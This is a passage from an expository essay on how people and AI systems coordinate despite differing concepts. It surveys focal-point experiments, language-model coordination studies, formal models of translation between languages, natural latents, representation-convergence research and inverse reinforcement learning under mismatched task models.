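Charness and Sontuoso tested the theory on 108 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants saw six shapes in three colours, and the computer then moved three of the shapes into a column. Participants typed their own labels for these three objects, guessed how likely others were to choose each one, and chose one themselves. Partners earned $1.25 each if they chose the same object and nothing otherwise. Each participant played ten games with different sets of objects and randomly assigned partners, and got no feedback between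 games.

Half the participants, the baseline group, did only this. The other half, the all-aware group, also answered three questions before choosing, about how likely it was that other participants had noticed the colours, the shapes, and the order in which the computer had picked the objects. All-aware participants always had baseline partners and knew those partners wouldn't see the questions.

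Like the solicitor's checklist, the questions give no information, but someone who wasn't considering the order has to start considering it to answer the question about it.

On average, all-aware participants put the chance that others had noticed colour at 87%, shape at 83% and order at 71%, whereas a standard model with no unawareness implies that they should be sure others notice everything. Their answers also varied from person to person and from game to game, which contradicts Bacharach's assumption that a fixed share of players notices each feature and that everyone knows these shares. Participants' choices generally followed their beliefs. The more likely they thought it was that others had noticed colour, the more often they picked an object of an odd colour, and the same was true of shape. Belief that others had noticed the order was associated with picking the top object, but the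 evidence was weaker.

The questions also changed what people chose. Baseline participants picked the top object 40% of the time, the middle one 33% and the bottom one 27%, while all-aware participants picked them 50%, 26% and 24% of the time. When a set contained both an odd colour and an odd shape, all-aware participants chose the odd colour significantly less often.

Noticing more features made coordination worse. Two baseline participants would have matched 50.2% of the time, compared with 44.6% for an all-aware participant and a baseline partner, and the mixed pairs had the lower rate in all six sessions. The researchers calculated these expected rates from everyone's choices so that the luck of the pairings wouldn't affect the result. The baseline pairs are hypothetical, since no two baseline participants played together.

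An example with invented numbers shows how this fall can happen. Suppose baseline participants choose three objects 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two of them match with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54%. If the questions lead all-aware participants to choose the same objects 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, an all-aware participant matches a baseline partner with probability 0.42 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 48%. The probability falls because the partner still favors the popular object, so switching to a less popular one makes a match less likely.

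Because the partners' behaviour hadn't changed, an all-aware participant who predicted it correctly would have matched at least as often as before. The extra features must have hurt because participants misjudged which ones their partners were using. Participants' guesses about other people's choices fit this explanation. When the top object had an odd colour or shape, the questions raised the share of people participants expected to choose it only from about 41% to 42%. When it had neither, the expected share rose from about 33% to 36%. The expected share therefore rose mainly in games where partners had less reason to choose the top object.

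The experiment tests a mild form of unawareness, because everyone could see that one object was at the top. Charness and Sontuoso count people as aware of a feature only if they take it into account when choosing. Some participants may have noticed the order, dismissed it, and then reconsidered when asked about it. The researchers reply that the questions treated all three features alike and so gave no reason to favour one. That rules out a hint about the right answer, but the results alone don't show whether participants had overlooked a feature or noticed it and set it aside.

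Coordination seems to suffer when one player privately notices more than the other. *The Doors of Perception* (Charness and Sontuoso, 2019), an earlier version of the work with different data, included three further treatments in which everyone saw the same labels for the objects, based on colour, shape or order. Coordination rates rose in these treatments. A shared label partly substitutes for a conversation because it draws both players' attention to the same feature.

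### Do language models share people's focal points?

Ballestero and colleagues put twelve open-ended questions to 301 people in the United States and to 16 language models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in November 2025. Participants had to name a city, a colour, a disease and so on. Some had only to give a valid answer, some had to match another participant of the same kind (human or model), and some had to differ from one. The table shows how often two independent answers agreed:

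| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of a model match far more often than people do, but most of this agreement occurs even when matching isn't rewarded. A program that always gave the same answer would match its copies perfectly without identifying which answer stands out. The rise from 58% to 72% is better evidence of strategic reasoning, because it shows that the models adjust their answers when matching is rewarded. Their similarity makes it harder for copies to succeed when they have to choose different answers.

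In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in newer models. They had 13 models play one-shot games against copies of themselves, and scaled the payoffs so that −1 was the worst joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of game. Several smaller models did well when the players had to choose the same action, but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones.

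When a person is paired with a model, it matters more whether the two favour the same answers. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, people and models who were trying to match had the same most common answer on only four of the twelve topics, and those answers were blue, rose, pizza and honesty. On other topics, people favoured New York, cancer and the letter A, while the models favoured Paris, influenza and the letter E.

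The published shares of the five most common answers give a rough estimate of how often a person and a model would match. Multiplying the two sides' shares for each answer and averaging over the topics gives about 30%, almost the same as the estimate for two people. The estimate is 79% for flowers but only 12% for diseases. A model that always gave the most common human answer would do much better, matching people about 49% of the time. However, the estimate doesn't measure how well either side can predict the other, because the models were trying to match another model and the people were trying to match another person.

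In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered for a study published in 2010. They measured coordination by multiplying the chance that two players choose the same option by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

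When people had to match, they scored 1.85 on average in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Mixing their answers with those of the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B lowered these scores by 0.54 and 0.87. A mixed sample still contains pairs of people and pairs of model answers, so the loss for human-model pairs must have been greater. The prompt had again described the model's partner as another language model. When it instead described a human partner from the same city and told the model to choose as a local would, the losses shrank to 0.09 and 0.49.

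A model may do better with people when the relevant feature is physical distance. In the Bargaining Table game, two players separately assign each disc on a board to themselves or the other player. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and otherwise both lose a fifth of it. Assigning each disc to the nearer player is an obvious way to agree. When Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B's choices with recorded human choices, the two players earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for two people. Because the players also compete for the discs, the higher total may have come from the model claiming fewer of the ones that people wanted, rather than from a better sense of what stands out.

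### From answers to categories

Two groups can have equal coordination scores but different focal points. One of the Nottingham questions offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match favoured Florida and scored 2.88. The models tended to take whichever option came first, but when Aharon and colleagues advised them to choose the option most unlike the others, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. The advised models coordinated with each other about as well as people did, but would have done badly with a human partner.

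The change of prompt also shows that the models could already tell Ontario apart from the American states but didn't use that distinction until the prompt directed them to it, much like a participant who sees the order of the objects without considering it. If a prompt had made no difference, that wouldn't have proved they lacked the distinction, because they could have had it and treated it as irrelevant.

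People and models may also answer differently because they have different information. When Ballestero and colleagues asked people and models to name a month, 36% of the people trying to match said November, while the models' most common answer was January. The people took part on 24 November, so many of them probably named the current month. The models' prompts didn't mention the date, so the two sides could fail to match even if they had the same concept of "the current month".

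Models' written reasoning can suggest which feature they used, but it isn't conclusive. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. On other questions, Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B wrote long explanations and then defaulted to the first option in the list. Asking it to reason for longer didn't reliably improve its coordination.

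Charness and Sontuoso's objects may allow a better test, because colour, shape and position can each single out a different object. An experimenter could vary the sets and check which feature a model's choices follow. In the set of years, replacing 1979 with 1977 would leave no primes, so a model that had relied on primes would have to choose another way. But if two features picked out the same option in every set, the experimenter could not tell from the choices alone which one the model was using.

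## Translating between two sets of concepts

Players who notice different features can still work together if each can restate the other's words in their own terms. Sometimes the translation is exact, as when a buyer who thinks in inches converts a seller's centimetres. The file-clearing assistant has no way to express "needed" exactly, so it has to use an approximation, and which files it keeps depends on which approximation it uses.

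### Inner and outer translation

*Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) defines the best approximations that a language allows. In its main example, two people discuss the price of a barrel of oil. One describes it in steps of 10 dollars and the other in steps of 100 yuan, which are worth 15 dollars. When the yuan speaker says the price is between 500 and 700 yuan, or 75 to 105 dollars, the dollar speaker cannot express that range exactly in steps of 10 dollars.

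The inner translation is the broadest dollar statement that implies the original. Here it is "between 80 and 100 dollars", because any broader dollar statement would include prices that the yuan speaker has ruled out. The outer translation is the narrowest dollar statement that the original implies, "between 70 and 110 dollars". If the two are the same, the translation is exact.

| Yuan statement | Its limits in dollars | Inner translation | Outer translation |
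|---|---|---|---|
| 400 to 500 | 60 to 75 | 60 to 70 | 60 to 80 |
| 500 to 600 | 75 to 90 | 80 to 90 | 70 to 90 |
| 400 to 600 | 60 to 90 | 60 to 90 | 60 to 90 |
| 500 to 700 | 75 to 105 | 80 to 100 | 70 to 110 |

Suppose the yuan speaker tells the dollar speaker to buy oil whenever the price is between 500 and 700 yuan. A dollar speaker who follows the outer translation will buy at 72 dollars (480 yuan), which the yuan speaker will see as a plain breach of the order. One who follows the inner translation won't buy at 78 dollars (520 yuan) and will look lazy or timid. Both have understood the order as well as their language allows. If unwanted purchases are the worse mistake, the inner translation is safer for a permission, and the outer translation is safer for a prohibition such as "never buy between 500 and 700 yuan".

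In the model, a language is a set of statements that its speaker can combine with "not", "and" and "or", plus the statements the speaker takes for granted, such as that the price can't have two values at once. A state is a way of marking every statement true or false without contradicting logic or anything the speaker takes for granted. Each language therefore generates its own state space, and the model doesn't start with one that both speakers share.

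A translation consists of an inner and an outer rule in each direction. Guerdjikova and colleagues call it consistent if it satisfies three axioms:

1. A dollar statement implies the inner translation of a yuan statement exactly when the dollar statement's own outer translation into yuan implies that yuan statement. The same holds with the currencies swapped.
2. The inner translation of a statement implies its outer translation.
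3. The inner translation of "not A" is the negation of the outer translation of A, restricted to possibilities that A's speaker can conceive of.

The first axiom rules out inner translations that are narrower than necessary. For example, the outer translation of "between 90 and 100 dollars" is "between 600 and 700 yuan", which implies "between 500 and 700 yuan". The inner translation of "between 500 and 700 yuan" must therefore include the prices from 90 to 100 dollars. Translating it as only "between 80 and 90 dollars" would say nothing false, but would break the axiom by leaving those prices out. By the third axiom, the inner translation of "not between 500 and 700 yuan" is "below 70 dollars, or at least 110 dollars".

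The axioms imply that translating a statement piece by piece can lose information. "Between 400 and 500 yuan, or between 500 and 600" has an exact translation as a whole, 60 to 90 dollars. But the inner translations of its two halves are 60 to 70 and 80 to 90 dollars, which omit the range from 70 to 80. Outer translations cause a problem when statements are joined with "and". The price can't be in both yuan ranges, but their outer translations overlap between 70 and 80 dollars, so a contradiction in yuan becomes a statement in dollars that seems consistent.

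### What the joint state space guarantees

The main theorem applies to complete languages, which include every language with finitely many distinct statements. A translation between such languages satisfies the three axioms exactly when the statements of both can be represented as sets of states in a joint state space with two properties. A statement's inner translation must be the largest set in the other language that fits inside it, and its outer translation must be the smallest that contains it. In the oil example, the joint states are the bands between neighbouring boundaries of either kind, such as 70 to 75 dollars, 75 to 80 and 80 to 90. Neither speaker can single out the band from 75 to 80.

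In *Interactive Unawareness*, the projections in the lattice of state spaces connect a vocabulary only with richer or poorer ones. The theorem also covers the dollar and yuan languages, which, like the person's and the assistant's ways of sorting files, each make distinctions the other lacks.

A consistent translation may still be useless. Any two finite languages fit into some joint state space, because a modeller can pair every state of one with every state of the other. Statements in the two languages then have no bearing on each other, so the inner translation of any informative statement is a contradiction and its outer translation is a tautology. The assistant is in almost this position with "this file is needed", because recently opened and stale files both include some the person needs and some junk. The inner translation is a contradiction, and the outer translation is "this file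 is either recently opened or stale", which is true of every file.

The axioms also don't determine which translation is correct. A Spanish speaker calls the two sides of a coin *cara* and *cruz*. A dictionary satisfies all three axioms whether it translates *cara* as "heads" or as "tails". To find out which is right, the Spanish speaker and an English speaker need something outside the two languages, such as watching a coin land together.

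Statements with exact translations form what Guerdjikova and colleagues call a common language. For the oil traders, it consists of price ranges in steps of 30 dollars, or 200 yuan. If they kept to these ranges, they couldn't misunderstand each other about the price. A translator can check whether a statement belongs to the common language by using the outer translation in both directions and seeing whether the statement comes back unchanged. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" fails this check because it becomes "between 70 and 110 dollars" and then "between 400 and 800 yuan". Starting with the inner translation would hide the mismatch. That gives "between 80 and 100 dollars", which leaves out prices at both ends, but its outer translation is "between 500 and 700 yuan" again.

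Translations among three or more agents can be inconsistent even if every pair has an exact translation. Suppose Ann's "high" is Bob's "high" and Bob's "high" is Carol's "high", but Carol's dictionary matches her "high" with Ann's "low". Each pair can translate back and forth without loss, but a message passed from Ann to Bob to Carol and back to Ann reverses its meaning. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that a network of reversible translations is consistent exactly when every loop returns a message with its original meaning. In a connected network, the number of loops that need a separate check is the number of links minus the number of agents plus one. Three agents with three links therefore need one check, and ten agents with a direct translation between every pair need 36.

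### Possibilities that one language leaves out

So far, the oil traders have divided the same range of prices differently. Now suppose the yuan speaker knows that oil prices can be negative, as they briefly were early in the Covid pandemic, while the dollar speaker takes it for granted that they can't. "Below 200 yuan" then includes negative prices. Its inner translation is "below 30 dollars", which to the dollar speaker means 0 to 30 dollars. It has no outer translation, because even the broadest statement in the dollar language leaves out negative prices. Guerdjikova and colleagues mark the gap with an asterisk, which stands for everything the dollar speaker can conceive of and possibly more.

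The dollar speaker has no reason to notice anything wrong, because "below 200 yuan" and "below 30 dollars" look like a perfect match to someone who has never thought of negative prices. Only the modeller sees the asterisk, since a speaker who could add it would already suspect that something was missing.

Negation is the easiest part to get wrong. The dollar speaker's "below 30 dollars" translates into yuan as "between 0 and 200 yuan". A yuan speaker who simply negated this would get "at least 200 yuan, or negative", but the dollar speaker's "not below 30 dollars" does not include negative prices. The restriction in the third axiom removes these negative prices.

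Words that a dictionary lists as equivalent can pose the same problem. In another of Guerdjikova and colleagues' examples, an English speaker and a Spanish speaker agree that every animal under discussion is a mammal or lays eggs, but only the English speaker has heard of the platypus, a mammal that lays eggs. For the Spanish speaker, *mamífero* excludes animals that lay eggs. Its exact translation is therefore "animal that doesn't lay eggs", and the obvious choice, "mammal", is too broad. "Mammal" has no outer translation into the Spanish speaker's terms.

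Inexact translation also turns a single probability into a range. Suppose the dollar speaker assigns a probability of 20% to oil prices from 70 to 80 dollars, 30% to 80 to 90, 20% to 90 to 100 and 10% to 100 to 110. The inner translation of "between 500 and 700 yuan" then has a probability of 50% and the outer one 80%, so the probability of the original is from 50% to 80%. The dollar speaker's beliefs about oil are precise, and the vagueness comes entirely from the translation.

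This can prevent trade. Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if the price falls in the yuan range. A cautious dollar speaker would pay at most 50 cents to buy the ticket and charge at least 80 cents to issue it, so they would neither buy nor issue it at 65 cents. A yuan speaker who thinks the ticket is worth 70 cents might wrongly conclude that the dollar speaker has a different forecast or is bargaining hard.

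If the outer translation doesn't exist, the range has no upper end. The dollar speaker may put the chance of a price below 30 dollars at 5%, but nothing in the dollar language sets an upper limit on the probability of "below 200 yuan". Guerdjikova and colleagues point out that speakers who leave out a real possibility must have some incorrect probabilities, while speakers whose categories are only coarse need not.

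### Hidden quantities and natural latents

Both traders can look up the oil price, but people also explain what they see with quantities that nobody observes directly. The model of two languages helps less there, because someone has to know which hidden quantities correspond before writing down what implies what. Wentworth and Lorell take up this harder case. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that, whatever latent variable Bob uses, hers is a function of it, so that anyone who knew the value of his could calculate hers.

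A gas in a closed container shows what she needs. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in two well-separated regions of the gas, after it has settled to an even temperature. The temperature has two properties:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable. Once you know the temperature, the molecules in one region tell you nothing more about the molecules in the other.
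- **Redundancy:** each observation on its own determines the latent variable. You could work out the temperature from either region.

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. A complete list of the molecules in the first region would satisfy mediation, but you couldn't reconstruct it from the second region. A constant would satisfy redundancy, because you know it without looking at either region, but it wouldn't explain why the two regions are equally hot.

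Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. In outline:

1. If the temperature is redundant, Alice can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always match.
2. Fix any value of Bob's latent variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so the two calculated temperatures are independent too.
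3. Independent quantities that always match can't vary. If each could be 20 or 30 degrees, one would sometimes be 20 while the other was 30. Bob's latent variable therefore fixes the temperature.
4. For the converse, note that Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is fixed it can't vary with anything. Alice's latent variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob might equally have used X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well, which is redundancy.

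If both latent variables are natural, each is a function of the other, and they differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit.

The theorem's conditions rarely hold exactly in real cases, so it comes with error bounds, measured in bits. (One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.) In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always gives the same majority as the first, unless the coin is almost fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

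### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes, as Wentworth and Lorell state explicitly, that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into observations. This division affects which latents are natural. Temperature, for example, is a natural latent over large regions of a gas but not over single molecules, because the speed of one molecule is weak evidence of the temperature. The theorem therefore extends a partial agreement about categories that Alice and Bob already have.

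Bob's latent variable must also explain the whole connection between the two observations. The theorem wouldn't apply if he predicted well from a stored table of how often each combination occurs, without using such a variable.

Agreement on predictions is a harder assumption to satisfy for humans and AI systems. The error bounds allow for small failures of mediation and redundancy, but the theorem requires both agents to assign the same probabilities to the observations. An AI system that forecasts much better than people violates this condition in the areas where its concepts might be most useful to them.

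Even if all the assumptions hold, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each of the two observations determines the same quantity and the observations are independent given that quantity. Whether a person needs a tax record doesn't meet this condition, because neither the file's contents nor the history of when someone opened it determines the need. Even if the assistant with an activity score matched the person's forecasts of which files people will open, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that anyone could calculate need from the score.

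Many useful quantities are only roughly redundant. Suppose a cold room tends to fog your mirror and give you goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, seeing one sign doesn't help you predict the other, and once you have seen one sign, seeing the other adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature. But you can't work out the exact temperature from either sign. A 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, announced a proof that whenever such a noisy latent variable exists, there is also one that each observation nearly determines. In this example, that variable would be roughly whether the room is cold enough for the mirror to fog. One step of the proof was invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026. The result makes the theory more widely applicable, but the concept it provides is coarser than the original one.

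### Could a set of concepts be untranslatable?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that evidence could settle a translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. The linguist could detect a dictionary that swaps "heads" and "tails" by watching a coin land, but Quine's rival translations all fit everything the linguist could observe.

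The formal models mostly bypass Quine's difficulty rather than solve it. "There is a rabbit here" and "there is an undetached part of a rabbit here" are true in the same states, so in a joint state space they are the same event and each translates the other exactly. That may be enough for people and AI agents to predict and instruct each other, but it is not enough if people later meet a case where the two concepts give different answers, as the person's and the assistant's reasons for ignoring the tax records did.

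In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have grounds for believing in a wholly untranslatable language. He reasoned that an interpreter can treat a creature's noises as statements only after finding that many of them are true in circumstances the interpreter can recognise. He also held that we can describe two points of view as different only against some common background. A joint state space is such a background, and it belongs to the modeller, who can describe price bands that neither trader can.

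Davidson's argument gives limited reassurance about AI systems. A network that predicts the weather well must be tracking something, so people have reason to take it seriously even if no one can translate its internal variables. His argument is also strongest against total failure of translation, whereas a failure to translate one concept was enough to lose the tax records. He did argue against partial failure too, because he saw no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. The assistant's case does seem to have such a line, because an assistant has an estimate of need to correct only if it has that concept.

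AI researchers disagree about whether different minds will form the same concepts in practice. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same compact summaries of the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes this hypothesis and argues against it. Natural latents give one reason to expect convergence. They are the smallest variables that account for the connection between observations, so a system with limited capacity should tend to pass information through them. They are also the largest variables that each observation determines on its own, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track them. Wentworth and Lorell don't offer this argument as a theorem.

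Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI systems to think in concepts that are utterly alien to people. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their differences about AI to this expectation and gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it. If he is, a faithful translation of a human concept might exist but be enormously long, perhaps too long for the system to store. That would make it harder to train a model to answer in human terms or to teach people a machine's concepts.

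Yudkowsky's reply narrows the disagreement. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, because electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expects less agreement on concepts tied to what an agent can do, and least on those that depend on the agent's own workings, among which he includes human values. For example, people find things easy or hard to understand because thinking takes effort, and a system without anything like effort might have no such category. Another commenter objected that a system that predicts people well would need variables for what they value, since treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to forecast what they do. That seems right, but it only shows that the system would have the concept available for prediction.

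### Measuring agreement

When a neural network processes an image or a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks' lists aren't directly comparable, but researchers can check whether items with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared picture of reality. The research institute IAIFI reports that Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang have since proved that perfect convergence can occur in deep linear networks, which are much simpler than the models people use.

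*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for convergence was an artefact. Some popular similarity scores rise with the length of the lists, even for unrelated representations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score well by luck.

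To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures were no longer paired with their own captions, and recalculated the best match many times. They then counted only the part of the real score above what shuffling could produce. If shuffled data often reached 0.5, for example, a real score of 0.6 would become (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They applied this correction to 204 pairs, each consisting of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items, the correction lowered the correlation between a pair's score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45.

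A second kind of score finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and measures what fraction of them the models share, which would be about 1% by chance. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

This conclusion may have mixed up two differences, because the score that survived the correction was local and also didn't require distances to match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by linking all the items in each representation into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counting the links that two models shared. This measures large-scale structure without requiring the lengths to agree. After the same correction, the models still converged.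 When the lengths had to match as well, agreement weakened both locally and globally, and the trend with capability flattened. The difference that mattered was therefore whether a score compared relations or distances, rather than whether it was local or global. Whether distances converge is still an open question, however, because *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA when it is applied to a best match over layers.

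If two systems agree on which things are most similar to each other, a person could teach one of them a category with a few examples and expect it to extend the category in a familiar way. But instructions often depend on where a category ends, and this agreement helps less with that. Two models can both treat an old tax return as most similar to other tax returns and still differ on whether tax returns as a group are more like contracts or junk.

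A variable that responds to every cat in a set of pictures may represent cats, or it may represent cats and anything else that resembles them in such pictures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this doubt, which goes back to Quine's rabbit example. It argues that similarity scores can't distinguish these possibilities and may partly reflect accidental correlations. It suggests looking at what a system uses its representations for.

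*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) comes closer to doing so, with language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before they settle on an answer, and most of all on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612). The paper concludes that training pushes models apart, and that the remaining similarity reflects shared design and shared data. Training doesn't change a model's size, so size alone can't explain the drop. But untrained networks that share a design may score high because they transform inputs in similar ways, even though they have learned no concepts. The comparison shows that a high score can occur without shared concepts, but it doesn't establish that training makes concepts diverge.

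These measurements all compare models with other models, but researchers have also compared models with people. They collected 4.7 million judgements about similarity within sets of three objects from language models, including some that handle images. The judgements covered 1,854 natural objects and could be summarised with 66 dimensions. People could interpret these dimensions, which were similar but not identical to those behind human judgements. The dimensions also corresponded to patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces.

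Such results count against the claim that everything inside an AI system is alien. They do much less to settle the dispute between Wentworth and Yudkowsky, because both expect agreement about objects and captioned pictures. The pattern in *Convergence Without Understanding*, with more agreement on input than on reasoning, looks like the gradient that Yudkowsky described. The paper compares it to mammal brains, which detect edges in much the same way across species but use what they see very differently. But the paper studied reasoning problems, not concepts such as effort or value, so it supports his view only indirectly.

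## Inferring goals from behaviour through the wrong concepts

Most observers can't inspect an agent's internal representations, so they must infer its goals from its behaviour. The main formal method for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and a program learns behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published application in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

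Inferring travellers' preferences from their routes works well if they know the roads. Someone who takes the long way round because they have never heard of a tunnel will seem to dislike tunnels. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. An observer who assumes the person knows about the lane may conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

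### Adding the actor's picture of the task

The standard method describes a task by its states, the available actions, and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Let R be a candidate reward function and ζ the observed sequence of states and actions. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

P(ζ | R) is the probability that somebody with the reward function R would have acted this way, if they planned well apart from some random error. Calculating it requires an assumption about what the person expected each action to lead to. The standard method takes these expectations from T, the observer's own model of the task, so a mismatch between the person's concepts and the observer's can affect the result.

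Rane and colleagues replace T with a construal, the simplified version of a task that a person plans with. The pedestrian's construal might treat the bike lane as part of the pavement. Construals needn't be careless. According to the theory of value-guided construal, which Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022, people include a detail when it improves their plan by enough to justify the effort of thinking about it. The observer then infers the reward function and the construal, written T̃, together:

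P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

In an invented example, an observer initially assigns a 99% probability to a pedestrian wanting to avoid bicycles and 1% to their wanting to be hit. Among people who know about the bicycle lane, those who want to avoid bicycles stand in it 0.1% of the time, and those who want to be hit stand in it 90% of the time. An observer who uses the standard method and sees the pedestrian in the lane becomes 90% sure that they want to be hit. Now suppose the observer allows a 20% chance that the pedestrian hasn't noticed the lane, and that people who haven't noticed it stand there half the time whatever they want. The probability that the pedestrian wants to be hit is then only 8%, and the probability that they haven't noticed the lane is 93%.

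### How large the error can be

To measure the possible damage, Rane and colleagues use a bound from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It compares two programs that learn from the same person's behaviour, one that allows for the construal and one that doesn't, and limits how far apart their total rewards can be on the true task:

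gap ≤ γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

The discount γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. The mismatch d measures how much the construal differs from the true transition function. For each state and action, the two assign a probability to every possible next state, and d is the largest sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities for any state and action.

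With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 9. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the gap can't exceed 10 anyway. (If rewards can go down to −1, the largest possible gap is 20.) A mismatch of 0.1 is small, since it means that the two models differ on at most 5% of outcomes for any one action. The bound therefore allows for a nearly total failure even when the misunderstanding is slight, but it doesn't show that one will happen. With rewards from 0 to 1, the bound exceeds 10 once the mismatch is above about 0.11, so it no longer excludes any possible gap.

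The gap is much smaller in Viano and colleagues' own example. An expert chooses between a good option, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and a bad one, which gives −1. In the expert's environment the good option leads to the bad result 5% of the time, while in the learner's environment it always works. The learner tries to match how often the expert reached each result, so it picks the bad option 5% of the time, as if the expert had chosen the bad result on purpose. This lowers the learner's return by 0.9, which is a tenth of the bound.

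The theorem's formula may not apply unchanged to the bike lane, which is a slightly different case. Viano and colleagues assume that the expert's environment actually works differently from the learner's, whereas the pedestrian shares the observer's street and is wrong about it.

### The bakery in the courtyard

Rane and colleagues demonstrate the error in simulations. In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. In some layouts, buildings surround the bakery, and she can reach it only through one that happens to be unlocked. The simulations represent this with mazes of solid blocks, some of which have notches that people can walk through. A walker who overlooks a notch treats the whole block as a wall. The researchers simulated walkers who did or didn't notice the notches and who preferred one goal or the other, and ran each kind through three mazes.

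The difficult case is a walker who prefers the bakery but overlooks the notches. She goes to the bakery in the one maze with an open path to it and settles for fast food in the other two. The standard method infers, with high confidence, that she prefers fast food. The joint method infers the right preference, because a walker who likes the bakery and doesn't notice notches would take all three routes. When walkers did notice the notches, the two methods performed about equally well.

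A hundred people then watched replays of the same routes and judged whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In the difficult case 70% of them got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's. These correlations rest on only four cases, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The 70% is more informative, because a person who only counted visits would have chosen the wrong goal.

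However, the instructions helped participants a good deal. They explained that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches, and participants had to say whether each walker had realised that the notches were open. Even with this help, 30% went wrong. The study shows that most people can allow for a blind spot once someone has pointed it out, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

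### When no goal fits

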